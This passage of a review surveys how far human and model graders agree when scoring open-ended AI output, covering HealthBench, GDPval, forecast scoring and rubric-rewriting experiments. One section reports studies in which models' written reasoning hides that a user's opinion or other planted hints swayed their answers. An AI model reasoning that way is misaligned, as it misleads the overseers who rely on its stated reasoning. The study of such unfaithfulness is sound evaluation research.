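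Adding graders reduces bias only if they make different mistakes. If the correlation between graders' biases is ρ, Arbuzov shows that k graders remove bias only as well as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent graders would. With a correlation of 0.9, twelve graders remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones. Their random errors average out to 0.29 of a single grader's, so the panel's scores are much steadier than one grader's but almost as biased. A panel of model judges that all accept a bare list would have this problem.

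### Forecasts scored against a doubtful outcome

Mistaken rulings affect forecasts differently, because forecasters can see them coming. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p, and that the resolver records the wrong outcome in a random share e of cases. The probability that the resolver records a yes is

q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

If the forecaster reports r, the expected Brier score is

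q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it is smallest when r equals q. A forecaster who is 95% sure of the event and expects 5% of rulings to be wrong should therefore report 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%.

The reward for shading the forecast is small. An honest report of 95% costs (0.95 − 0.905)², or about 0.002, on an expected score of about 0.086. But differences of this size can decide who ranks higher. Compare an honest forecaster with a timid one who also believes 95% but always reports 90%. With correct rulings, the honest forecaster does better by 0.0025 per question. With 5% of rulings flipped, the timid one does better by 0.002. Random flips never reverse the expected order of two models' pass rates as long as e is below one half, yet here they reverse the order of two forecasters. The reason is that the expected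 score under flipping equals

(1 − 2e) × (Brier score against the true outcome) + e × (r² + (1 − r)²)

and the last part is a penalty on confidence, which is lowest for a forecast of 50% and highest for 0% or 100%.

If the flip rate is known, the scoring can be repaired. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, construct scores that use the unreliable outcome but still make an honest report the best one. For equal flip rates the repaired score is

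((1 − e) × B − e × B′) / (1 − 2e)

where B is the Brier score against the recorded outcome and B′ is the score against the opposite one. At e = 0.05, a forecast of 95% gets −0.0475 if the record reads yes and 0.9525 if it reads no. When the event really happened, the record reads yes 95% of the time, and the average comes to 0.0025, exactly what a correct ruling would have given. *Replication Markets* (2020), on a project that forecast whether published research findings would replicate, describes using such scores with flip rates estimated from the participants' own predictions.

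This repair is unlikely to work for a contested question. Liu and Chen assume that each person's error rates stay the same from task to task and that, given the true answer, people's errors are independent of each other. But forecasters who read the same ambiguous sentence can easily misread it in the same way. The ruling also depends on how the resolver reads the sentence, and a forecaster can study the resolver, so the ruling isn't a random flip.

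Suppose a question has a broad reading and a narrow one, and anything that meets the narrow reading also meets the broad one. Everyone agrees the event has a 90% chance on the broad reading and a 20% chance on the narrow one. If w is the chance that the resolver uses the broad reading, the best report is 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w). A forecaster who puts w at 0.8 should report 76%, and one who puts it at 0.2 should report 34%, even though they have the same views about the world.

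Knowing the resolver can then improve a forecaster's score more than knowing the subject. With w at one half, a forecaster with no further information reports 55% and has an expected Brier score of 0.248. One who learns which reading the resolver will use, but nothing about the event, reports 90% for the broad reading or 20% for the narrow one, and has an expected score of 0.125. One who learns everything about the event, but not the reading, knows the ruling for certain unless the facts satisfy only the broad reading. There is a 70% chance of that, and the best report is then 50%, which scores 0.25. The expected score is therefore 0.7 × 0.25, or 0.175, which is worse than the 0.125 expected from knowing only the reading.

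A policy of annulling the question whenever the two readings disagree would remove this advantage. The best report would then be the probability of a yes given that the question is not annulled, which is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1), or 67%. But the resolver would have to annul the question 70% of the time, and forecasters would still have to predict whether the resolver would notice the disagreement and follow the policy.

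## How much graders agree on open-ended AI output

How much grading errors distort real scores depends on how often graders disagree and whether their disagreements follow a pattern. Researchers have measured this for many kinds of AI output, but they use different statistics and scales, and some test easier answers than others. Readers therefore can't tell which task is harder to grade by comparing a kappa from one study with a percentage from another.

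### Experts grading AI work

OpenAI's HealthBench benchmark scores models' answers in medical conversations against written criteria. To check the grading, physicians judged whether answers met individual criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes the 60,896 yes/no grades that 186 physicians gave to 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one of 34 criteria. 94% of cases had exactly two graders. The physicians passed the answer 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases. At that pass rate, two grades drawn at random would differ 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35% of the time, so alpha is a little under 0.4.

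HealthBench's own report, as Borgohain and Mariathas quote it, gives a lower figure for agreement between physicians, 55% to 75%, and the same range for agreement between physicians and a model judge. The figures are probably lower because they are macro F1 scores, not rates of raw agreement. Macro F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives failing grades as much weight as passing ones, however rare they are, so it falls when graders agree mainly on the passes. The physicians' macro F1 ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 by theme. But across the seven areas that the criteria cover, they disagreed on only 19% to 30% of cases, which means they agreed on 70% to 81%.

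For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), professionals wrote 1,100 law and finance tasks, each with a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria. Each criterion had to test one thing, contain all the information needed to score it, and be objective enough that most readers would agree on whether an answer satisfied it. Two experts then marked each criterion as present or absent in answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 of the tasks, and their kappa was 0.589. Three model judges graded the same answers. Their average kappa with the experts ranged from 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.605 for GPT-4.1, which agreed with the experts about as much as they agreed with each other.

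PRBench also reports that experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. An independent expert read each finished rubric and marked whether each criterion was clear and valid. The figure doesn't measure how often experts agree when grading answers, since two lawyers could both endorse a criterion such as "explains the main litigation risk" and still disagree about whether a particular answer does so.

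In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), graders compared whole pieces of work instead of ticking criteria. GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, with deliverables such as reports, spreadsheets and slide decks. A professional from the relevant occupation saw the request and ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The grade is 1 if the grader prefers the model's work to a human expert's, 0 if they prefer the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is 1 minus the difference between two grades, averaged over all pairs. It was 70.8% between human graders and 65.7% between humans and an automated grader based on GPT-5.

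These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement. Two graders who chose at random among win, tie and loss would score 56%, and two who randomly marked the model as losing 85% of the time and winning the rest would score 74.5%. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement for the weakest models, and suggest that graders can more easily tell those models' work from a human's. This is plausible, but chance agreement is also higher when a model usually loses, so some of the rise would appear even if graders had no such ability. Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa and alpha, which correct for chance, less directly applicable because their grades are ordered, although alpha has a version for ordered scales.

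GDPval's graders also had to weigh accuracy against structure, style and appearance. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, so two graders could see the same strengths in each output and still rank the outputs differently. Much of the preference data developers train on comes from similar comparisons.

### Criterion, physician or case

Borgohain and Mariathas used a statistical model to divide the variation in the physicians' grades among its sources. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, the physician for 2.4% and the case for the remaining 81.8%. The physician's share is small because few physicians were much stricter or more lenient than the rest. When they removed the grades of the seven most unusual physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

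The 15.8% for the criterion means that physicians passed some criteria more often than others. It doesn't measure bad wording, because pass rates would also differ between two perfectly clear criteria if one was harder to meet. To find out whether some criteria cause more disagreement than others, the researchers ran a second analysis with disagreement as the outcome. In that analysis, the criterion explained 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation, depending on the method.

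Even this small share can reflect differences between criteria that would matter to a rubric author. Most cases had two graders, so whether they split was largely a matter of chance, even if the underlying odds were known. If the share is 3.9%, the figure for a plain yes/no measure of disagreement, then disagreement rates have a standard deviation of about eight percentage points across criteria. Physicians would then split on about 31% of cases for a criterion one standard deviation above average and about 14% for one the same distance below.

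Only part of the 81.8% is disagreement. The rest is differences between answers that physicians see the same way, which the model counts in the case's share because it has no separate term for them. The disagreement rate allows a rough split. If two grades of the same case differ 22.5% of the time, the variance within cases is half of that, or 0.1125. This is about 62% of the total variance of 0.1807. After subtracting the 2.4% attributed to the physician, about 60 of the 81.8 percentage points are disagreement over particular answers, and about 22 are differences between answers on which physicians agree.

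The criterion's small share of the disagreement doesn't rule out ambiguous wording as a cause either. All 34 criteria came from a consensus process among physicians, so there may have been no really bad ones to stand out. A phrase can also be clear for most answers but ambiguous for one that the criterion's author didn't foresee, and the analysis would attribute the resulting disagreement to the case. Borgohain and Mariathas think such interactions between criterion and answer help explain why the case's share is so large.

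The best-supported cause of disagreement they found was missing information in the conversation. A separate group of physicians had tagged each conversation with the kind of uncertainty it contained, if any. Graders disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and on 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was that medicine has no settled answer. They disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous phrasing, perhaps because each grader filled in the gaps differently. Even so, the tags explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

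Criteria that call for a value judgment also produced more disagreement, though this explained only about 1% of it. The classification of criteria was not very reliable, apparently because "normative" was itself a vague category. Three language models sorted the criteria into factual, procedural and normative ones, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.43. (Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to more than two graders.)

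Some of the remaining disagreement may arise because individual physicians grade inconsistently. No physician graded the same HealthBench case twice, so the data can't show how much. In an earlier study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who examined the same breast biopsy twice repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time when the cells were atypical, a borderline category. Better criteria would not remove this kind of disagreement unless they also made borderline cases easier to recognize.

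### Model judges applying the same rubric

Model judges can grade thousands of answers under identical instructions, which makes patterns in their disagreement easier to see. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used *Autorubric*, an open-source framework for rubric grading, to have Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade reports by three "deep research" systems, which search the literature and write up what they find. The reports answered 65 open-ended research questions, each with its own rubric, for a total of 931 criteria. Both judges marked each criterion as met or unmet for each system, giving 2,793 pairs of verdicts. The two verdicts matched in 78.5% of the pairs, with a pooled kappa of 0.532.

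| System graded | Score from Sonnet 4.5 | Score from Gemini 3 Flash | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 0.692 | 0.810 | 75.4% | 0.398 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 0.620 | 0.771 | 77.2% | 0.497 |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 0.579 | 0.618 | 82.9% | 0.654 |

Agreement was lowest on the top-ranked system, Gemini DeepResearch, partly because kappa's chance correction is larger when most verdicts are passes. The reported figures imply that chance alone would produce about 59% agreement for Gemini DeepResearch and 51% for Grok3. At 51%, Gemini DeepResearch's kappa would have been about 0.50, so the chance correction accounts for about 0.10 of the 0.26 gap between the two systems' kappas. The rest of the gap exists because the judges agreed more often on Grok3. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that Grok3 was weak enough for both judges to notice the same omissions.

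Wording alone can't explain the difference in agreement between systems, because the judges applied the same 931 criteria to all three. Vague criteria could still contribute, since they cause the most disagreement on borderline answers, and the best system may have produced more of those. But judges would also disagree over a hard technical question or a long report that one of them read less carefully.

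In 452 of the 600 disagreements (75%), Gemini 3 Flash marked the criterion as met and Sonnet 4.5 marked it as unmet. If the two judges had only made random errors at similar rates, the split would have been closer to even. They may have applied different thresholds to vague criteria, or one may have required less evidence regardless of the wording. Nobody checked the verdicts independently, so the data don't show which judge was more accurate.

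Rao and Callison-Burch sorted criteria by keywords to see whether wording affected agreement. Judges disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts for criteria that called for critical analysis, such as an assessment of strengths and limitations, and on about 15% for criteria that asked for a list. This fits the idea that concrete criteria are easier to apply, but other results don't. Criteria about depth, which seem fairly holistic, had a disagreement rate of only 14.3%. Criteria that included a quantity had the highest rate, 36.7%, but this was based on only 30 verdicts. The categories also overlap, and criteria that ask for analysis may concern harder subject matter. Rao and Callison-Burch say the pattern does not establish that rewriting the criteria would help.

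Judges can disagree on many verdicts and still rank systems similarly. Both judges here put the three systems in the same overall order, but they agreed on the full order for only 15 of the 65 individual questions, when chance alone would give about 11. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), which tests models on magistrate-level legal tasks, four judges ranked the models almost identically, with a Kendall's coefficient of concordance of 0.984 (1 means all rankings match). Such agreement supports a leaderboard's rankings, but a developer who trains a model on individual grades can't rely on it.

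### Concrete and holistic criteria

The most striking case of agreement that varies by criterion comes from *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026), a preregistered comparison of two systems that answer questions about 24 research papers. One system retrieves relevant passages and writes an answer from them. The other first turns the papers into a wiki and browses it. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged both systems' answers to 13 questions, scoring them from 1 to 10 on four criteria, with descriptions for scores of 1, 5 and 10.

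Agreement here is a Spearman correlation, which is 1 if both judges rank the answers in the same order and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. It was 0.81 for connecting findings across papers, the only criterion with a countable definition, since an answer had to combine at least two papers. Agreement was 0.65 for the structure of the answer, 0.41 for noticing conflicts between findings, and 0.04 for groundedness, which is how well the answer's claims trace to the sources. On one question, GPT-5.4 gave the retrieval system 9 and the wiki 6 for groundedness, while Gemini gave them 4 and 10.

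The result fits the view that holistic wording causes disagreement, but Cochran points out that it can't establish this. There were only four criteria, they also differed in other ways, and nobody varied how concretely they were worded. Gemini gave the wiki's answers close to 10 on every criterion, which left little room for its scores to vary with GPT-5.4's. On connecting findings, both judges gave the wiki at least four more points than the retrieval system on average, and a gap that large would produce a high correlation between any two judges who noticed it.

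Correlating the judges' views of how much better the wiki did on each question removes any constant gap between the systems. On this measure, agreement was still highest for connecting findings, at 0.71, but it was close to 0.3 for the other three criteria, so the steady decline from concrete to holistic criteria disappeared. The sample was also only 26 answers, so a correlation of 0.04 is compatible with true values from roughly −0.35 to 0.4.

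Agreement between human raters and model judges is similarly uneven. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), both rated 300 samples of model behavior on five traits. The intraclass correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores match, was 0.51 for guardedness, 0.45 for verbosity, 0.42 for responsiveness, 0.16 for boldness and 0.12 for deference. The low agreement on deference is unsurprising, since it is harder to define than verbosity. But verbosity, the trait closest to something one could count, had lower agreement than guardedness.

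Judges also disagree for reasons unrelated to the criteria. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025), 12 judges scored the same answers ten times each, with some randomness in their output. The most stable judges gave their own most common score only 70% to 80% of the time, and the least stable 40% to 50% of the time. Judges whose scores vary this much under fixed wording will not agree closely with each other.

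Missing evidence can have an even larger effect. Later in Cochran's study, GPT-5.4 checked whether claims followed from the passages that the answers cited. A programming error cut every passage to its first 1,500 characters, which affected 128 of the retrieval system's 132 cited claims and none of the wiki's. Correcting the error changed 57 of the 132 verdicts. A rerun with the error left in changed only 19, so most of the difference came from the missing text. Someone who saw only the original verdicts might have blamed the definition of "supported".

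Two people then checked a sample of 100 of these claims. They agreed on 94, with a kappa of 0.81, while the corrected judge agreed with one of them on 69 and with the other on 65. All the remaining disagreements were over claims that the people called supported and the judge rated lower, usually as "partial". The two people had to apply the same boundary and hardly ever disagreed about it, which suggests that a vague boundary doesn't explain the judge's disagreements with them.

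One study gives better evidence that a rubric's wording can cause disagreement. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared two model judges with experts who had rated news summaries from 1 to 5. Alpha between each judge and the median expert was 0.48 to 0.64 on coherence, consistency and relevance. On fluency it was −0.42 for one judge and −0.11 for the other, which is worse than chance. The judges' rubric asked for text with no formatting problems, and every summary was in lower case. A judge that treated lower case as a formatting problem would mark down well-written sentences.

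The rubric probably isn't the whole explanation. Untrained crowd workers had rated the same summaries in the original dataset, and their agreement with the experts on fluency was also negative, at −0.39. Haldar and colleagues say only that their rubric may contribute. Testing whether it does would require removing the formatting clause and having the same judges regrade the same summaries, as some experiments on rewritten rubrics do.

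Graders can agree closely on open-ended output. *SLR-Eval* (2026) tests AI agents on designing specifications for real software. It compared nine model judgments on each of 39,698 response-criterion pairs. All nine agreed on 86% of the pairs, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.836. Two human reviewers who graded 852 pairs agreed on 89.6%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75. A software specification can be as free-form as a legal opinion, but graders may find it easier to agree on whether a specification includes a particular requirement than on whether an argument is sound.

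### Safety behavior and developers' specifications

Graders also agree closely on some safety questions, especially when the rubric names a specific fault to check for. In *SciIntBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed on whether models complied with research-integrity norms in 96.3% of 20,548 answers, with a kappa of 0.942. The figure leaves out 1,052 answers for which at least one judge gave no valid verdict, and these may not have been typical. When three people graded a sample, they agreed least, both with each other and with the model judges, on answers to prompts with a "covert" framing.

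*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests for undesirable dynamics in AI behavior, gave six people 30 answers each and asked whether each was an instance of a named violation. The six matched a model judge on 86.7% of the 180 comparisons, with a kappa of 0.71, and agreed with each other about as well.

Agreement between graders can depend heavily on how the question is posed. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) compared grades from Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B on the same 140 answers to risky requests. The two graders nearly always agreed on whether the model had complied (kappa 0.90). On a scale of how firmly it had refused, they gave the same score only 41.3% of the time, though they were within one point of each other 82.6% of the time.

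Whether a model's reasoning is "faithful" is harder to settle because researchers don't agree on what faithfulness requires. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this reasoning is faithful, researchers add a hint to a question, such as the user's opinion, and look for cases where the hint changes the answer. They then check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. A loose definition accepts any mention of the hint, while a stricter one requires the reasoning to present it as something the answer depends on.

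*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. A search for telltale words and phrases rated 74.4% of the cases faithful, and a pipeline that added model judges to this search rated 82.6% faithful. A separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4, applied a stricter standard and rated 69.7% faithful. The gap between the pipeline and Sonnet reached 30.6 percentage points for one model, Qwen3.5-27B. For two other models, Sonnet rated more cases faithful than the pipeline did, so no fixed correction would convert one measure into the other.

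A companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), breaks down the results by type of hint.

| Type of hint | Faithful according to the pipeline | Faithful according to Sonnet | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 97.3% | 53.9% | 43.4 |
| Unethical | 88.4% | 79.4% | 9.0 |
| Grader | 80.6% | 77.7% | 2.9 |
| Consistency | 68.6% | 35.5% | 33.1 |
| All hints, including metadata | 82.6% | 69.7% | 12.9 |

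Models almost always admit when a user's opinion has influenced them according to the pipeline, but little more than half the time according to Sonnet. Of these four hint types, sycophancy hints have the highest rate of admission under the pipeline and the third highest under Sonnet. A developer deciding which hidden influences to worry about would therefore reach different conclusions depending on the measure.

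The definition isn't the only difference between them, however. *Lie to Me* reports that Sonnet received the same prompt template as the pipeline's judges, so some of the gap must come from how the judges applied it and from the pipeline's word search. Long reasoning was also cut to 8,000 characters for Sonnet by removing the middle, where it could have missed an acknowledgment. The researchers had no large set of human labels to show which rate was closer to the truth, and creating one would have required choosing a definition first.

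Behavior specifications, which set out how developers want their models to behave, contain many contested terms of this kind. OpenAI's Model Spec is one of the most detailed. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, wrote requests that force a model to trade off two values, such as doing what the user asks and giving sound business advice. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then read the whole Model Spec and judged whether answers from five OpenAI models were compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Each pair of judges agreed about 70% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa for all three was 0.42.

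The researchers were most interested in requests where all five models failed, because these might expose a fault in the specification itself. Among the requests that drew the most varied answers, all five models failed on 9.7% when answers were judged by majority vote, with "ambiguous" counting as a failure. When one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer, the rate was 49.4%, even though the answers and the specification were the same.

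Zhang and colleagues used the judges' stated reasons to trace much of the disagreement to different interpretations of the specification's principles and wording. These reasons are more direct evidence about wording than a low kappa because they identify the passages that judges read differently. But a judge's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict. The requests were also chosen to be difficult, so agreement on everyday requests is probably higher.

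Judges can also agree on a reading that defeats the purpose of the rule, as with the dictionary of derogatory terms. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked models against individual statements from developers' specifications. Under one of OpenAI's statements, models should try to prevent imminent harm, but also avoid being prescriptive, disclaim expertise and offer only generic advice. When asked about an emergency, several models explained how to perform CPR, and the judges marked them non-compliant for giving instructions. Ahmed and colleagues regard this as a fault in the statement, since CPR is a way to prevent imminent harm.

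## Whether rewriting the criteria improves grading

If unclear wording causes some of the disagreement between graders, rewriting it should make them agree more, but their grades may not become more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) rewrote the criteria that model judges disagreed about, then measured how much the judges agreed with each other and with human experts. On one of three datasets, the judges agreed more with each other but not detectably more with the experts. On the other two, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

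### Rewriting what judges disagree about

Han and Kim used three collections of AI output that people had already graded. SummEval contains news summaries, which three experts scored from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. USR Topical-Chat contains chatbot replies, which three annotators scored for six qualities, such as sounding natural. The third was HealthBench, where physicians often disagree with each other. Han and Kim used each dataset's own guidelines as the original rubric.

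An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split each quality in the SummEval and USR rubrics into three to six sub-criteria. HealthBench's 34 criteria stayed as they were, for a total of 75 sub-criteria. Five judges (three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) then marked about a fifth of the items against each sub-criterion and gave their reasons. The share of the ten pairs of judges that gave different verdicts showed how contested a sub-criterion was.

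For each quality, the editor rewrote the most contested sub-criteria, up to five but never more than half of the quality's total. For each one, it received the items on which the judges had disagreed and the judges' reasons, but it never received human grades. If the judges had unanimously passed some items and unanimously failed others, the rubric also included up to two pairs of these as examples, each with one passed item and one failed item.

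All five judges then graded the remaining items with the original rubric, the edited one and several alternatives. The most important alternative was a control. The edited rubric had 23 edited sub-criteria, and for the control the editor edited 23 others in the same way, drawn at random from those it had not selected. Han and Kim decided beforehand that they would count a change in alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero.

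| Dataset | Change in alpha from original | Difference in alpha from control | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

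The last column reports Kendall's tau for SummEval, macro F1 for HealthBench and a Spearman correlation for USR, so its rows aren't comparable. Kendall's tau measures how often judges and experts put pairs of summaries in the same order.

SummEval's alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646, still below the 0.667 that researchers conventionally require even for tentative conclusions. Neither HealthBench nor USR met the criteria for an effect on either kind of agreement. HealthBench's agreement with physicians fell, with an interval that excludes zero, but the fall isn't significant after correction for the nine comparisons (p = 0.155). The edits to HealthBench may also have been too light to matter, because the five rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the graded items and none gained an example. USR's judges already agreed well on several qualities.

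The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, measures and tests under a version-control tag before the evaluation began, but did not use an outside registry, so readers have to trust their account of the dates. They list changes made after that tag, such as replacing one judge and relaxing a preliminary check that another judge had failed. They say they made these changes before any evaluation call and before extracting the human grades for the evaluation items.

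### What the control rules out

The control tested whether editing random sub-criteria would also produce the SummEval gain, since longer text and added examples might increase agreement among judges regardless of which sub-criteria were edited. The same editor revised the control sub-criteria under the same instructions, and more of them had examples (16 of 23, against 12 of 23 contested ones). Yet alpha was 0.572, almost the same as with the original rubric. Presenting the rubric as a list of sub-criteria had lowered alpha to 0.556. Editing the contested sub-criteria raised it by 0.090 from there, while editing the random ones raised it by 0.016.

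This shows that disagreement between judges can be used to find wording where an edit will increase their agreement. It doesn't show that the edits were good. The control sub-criteria were less contested before the edits, so there was less disagreement to remove.

A bias toward Claude doesn't explain the whole gain in agreement, although the editor and three of the judges are Claude models. On a sample of SummEval items, average kappa rose from 0.707 to 0.757 among the three Claude judges, and from 0.578 to 0.654 among three small judges from different companies, including one Claude model.

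The absence of a detectable gain in agreement with experts is weaker evidence than it may seem. Han and Kim compared the experts with the average of the five judges' scores, and averaging already cancels much of the judges' independent noise. By the standard Spearman–Brown formula, the average of k judges has a reliability of

k × a / (1 + (k − 1) × a)

where a is the reliability of one judge. If alpha stands in for a, the rise from 0.577 to 0.646 takes the five-judge average from about 0.87 to 0.90. Correlation with an outside standard grows with the square root of reliability, so removing pure noise would have raised agreement with experts by less than 2%. On a tau of 0.501 that is less than 0.01, well within the reported interval. (The calculation is rough, because tau is not an ordinary correlation.) The experiment therefore rules out a large improvement but not the small one that noise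 reduction alone would bring.

The comparison with the control is more worrying. Agreement with people was lower after editing contested sub-criteria than after editing random ones on all three datasets, by 0.022 on SummEval, 0.007 on HealthBench and 0.012 on USR. All three intervals include zero, though SummEval's barely does. If the edits had only removed noise, agreement should have been slightly higher after editing the contested sub-criteria. The pattern is too weak to establish harm, but it is what one would expect if some edits had narrowed a sub-criterion to a reading that the human graders did not share.

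### Edits that bring judges closer to people

Other researchers have raised AI graders' agreement with people by editing rubrics. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B mark school essays and judge whether AI answers followed instructions. They changed the rubrics they gave the models and compared the results with scores that people had given under the original rubrics.

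For essays, the full set of edits added context and three scored examples, and had the judge assess each criterion in a separate call. With GPT-4o, this beat assessing all the criteria in one call in every comparison, but the gain varied widely. Tau rose from 0.439 to 0.554 for word choice on one essay topic, and from 0.696 to 0.698 for content on another. Llama gained mostly from the separate calls. Adding the examples and context sometimes made it worse, as with word choice on the first topic, where its tau fell from 0.547 to 0.507.

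Asking each yes/no question in a separate call helped most on instruction-following, where it raised GPT-4o's tau from 0.167 to 0.464 and Llama's from 0.166 to 0.445. When the judges answered all the questions together, they leaned heavily toward yes. But asking for one overall score worked better than either method, with taus of 0.536 and 0.470. Huynh and colleagues suggest this may be because counting the share of yes answers gives every question the same weight, which people don't do. Splitting an overall judgment into checkable parts can therefore make each part easier to grade but the total less faithful to what people meant.

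Short examples also helped a little in *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of research reports with 2,593 criteria written by people. Adding a few examples in parentheses to each criterion raised macro F1 between judges and experts by 0.01 to 0.03 on pass/fail grades. When a language model expanded the criteria with qualifiers and further examples, macro F1 fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. Tossing a coin would score about 0.5 at best.

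Sharma and colleagues think the expansion changed the criteria's meaning and emphasis. Such a change could lower agreement with people's grades even if every expanded criterion was clear, because the judge would be applying a different standard. Having a model write the criteria doesn't seem to be a problem by itself. In one of Han and Kim's alternatives, the editor rewrote the whole rubric once, without information about disagreement and with an instruction to add no new requirements. This changed agreement with people by less than 0.01 on every dataset.

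The two experiments also used different kinds of examples. The essay examples included human markers' scores, so they showed the judge how people had applied the criterion. Han and Kim took theirs from items on which the judges were already unanimous, so those examples could only show the judges their own interpretation.

Human preference data can improve a rubric even when it makes judges agree less. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), a system for building and repairing general-purpose rubrics, starts from pairs of answers in which people preferred one. Some criteria, such as length, separated the two answers well but favored the preferred one only about half the time. Selecting criteria by how often they favored the preferred answer raised the judges' accuracy at predicting human preferences from 65.0% to 68.6%. Alpha between judges fell from 0.531 to 0.499, so choosing between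 the two rubrics by alpha would have meant picking the less accurate one.

### Removing criteria instead of rewriting them

A contested criterion can also simply be dropped. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, score each criterion by how often all the judges agree on it:

(outputs with unanimous verdicts + 1) / (outputs graded + 2)

At their strictest setting, they keep only criteria that score at least 0.80. A criterion with unanimous verdicts on nine of ten outputs scores 10/12, or 0.83, so they keep it. They drop a criterion with unanimous verdicts on only eight, because it scores 0.75. This method requires at least three judges but no human grades.

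On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks with human grades, filtering raised kappa between the judges' majority verdict and the human grades from 0.604 to 0.743. That gain is much larger than any in Han and Kim's experiment, but it measures something different. Rewriting keeps the criterion and tries to improve the verdicts on it, while filtering excludes the verdicts most likely to be wrong, so kappa on the remaining criteria can rise even if no verdict changes.

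Filtering also makes the rubric less complete. In the financial tasks, the strictest setting kept 286 of 624 criteria for one task type and 81 of 195 for another. A legal rubric filtered this way might keep "names the governing statute" but lose "weighs the litigation risk sensibly", which matters more to the client.

Unanimity among judges was also a weak predictor of agreement with people. On JudgmentBench, where people gave the reference grades, the correlation between unanimity and agreement with those grades was 0.127. It was higher in the financial tasks, at 0.59 and 0.56, but a language model gave the reference grades there. The judges also gave passing grades more often than people did, 56% to 63% of the time against 47%, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that filtering doesn't fully remove this mismatch.

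### Whether judges follow the wording

Rewriting can only work if judges respond to what a criterion says. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict a judge's verdicts from the text of the criterion, without the answer. On HealthBench criteria, the classifier was right 80% to 88% of the time, weighting passes and fails equally. Han and Kim cite this as evidence that wording can affect scores. A simpler explanation is that some requirements are harder to meet than others, and the text shows which. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say they have not established causation.

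They also tested the judge by reversing the meaning of criteria while leaving the answers unchanged. The verdict reversed for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. For the first model, the judge marked both the criterion and its reverse as unmet in 82% of cases. Some of these verdicts may be legitimate, since an answer that never mentions antibiotics fails both "recommends antibiotics" and "advises against antibiotics". But the judge also did poorly when the criterion stayed the same and an answer written to satisfy it was replaced with one written to violate it. The verdict changed in the right direction in 37.7% of pairs and in the wrong direction in 17.8%.

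The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model by current standards, and another small model wrote the reversed material, so stronger judges probably do better, though they still make related mistakes. While checking their judges, Han and Kim found that Claude Haiku 4.5 mishandled a HealthBench criterion that passes an answer only if it asks no follow-up questions. Haiku correctly wrote that the answer asked such questions and should fail, but it marked the criterion as met. This kind of error has nothing to do with what the criterion means, and stating the requirement positively or renaming the output from "met" to "pass" might fix it.

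### Rewriting "appropriately cautious"

Suppose a rubric for health advice contains the criterion "the answer is appropriately cautious", and judges keep disagreeing about it. An editor might replace it with the five conditions below.

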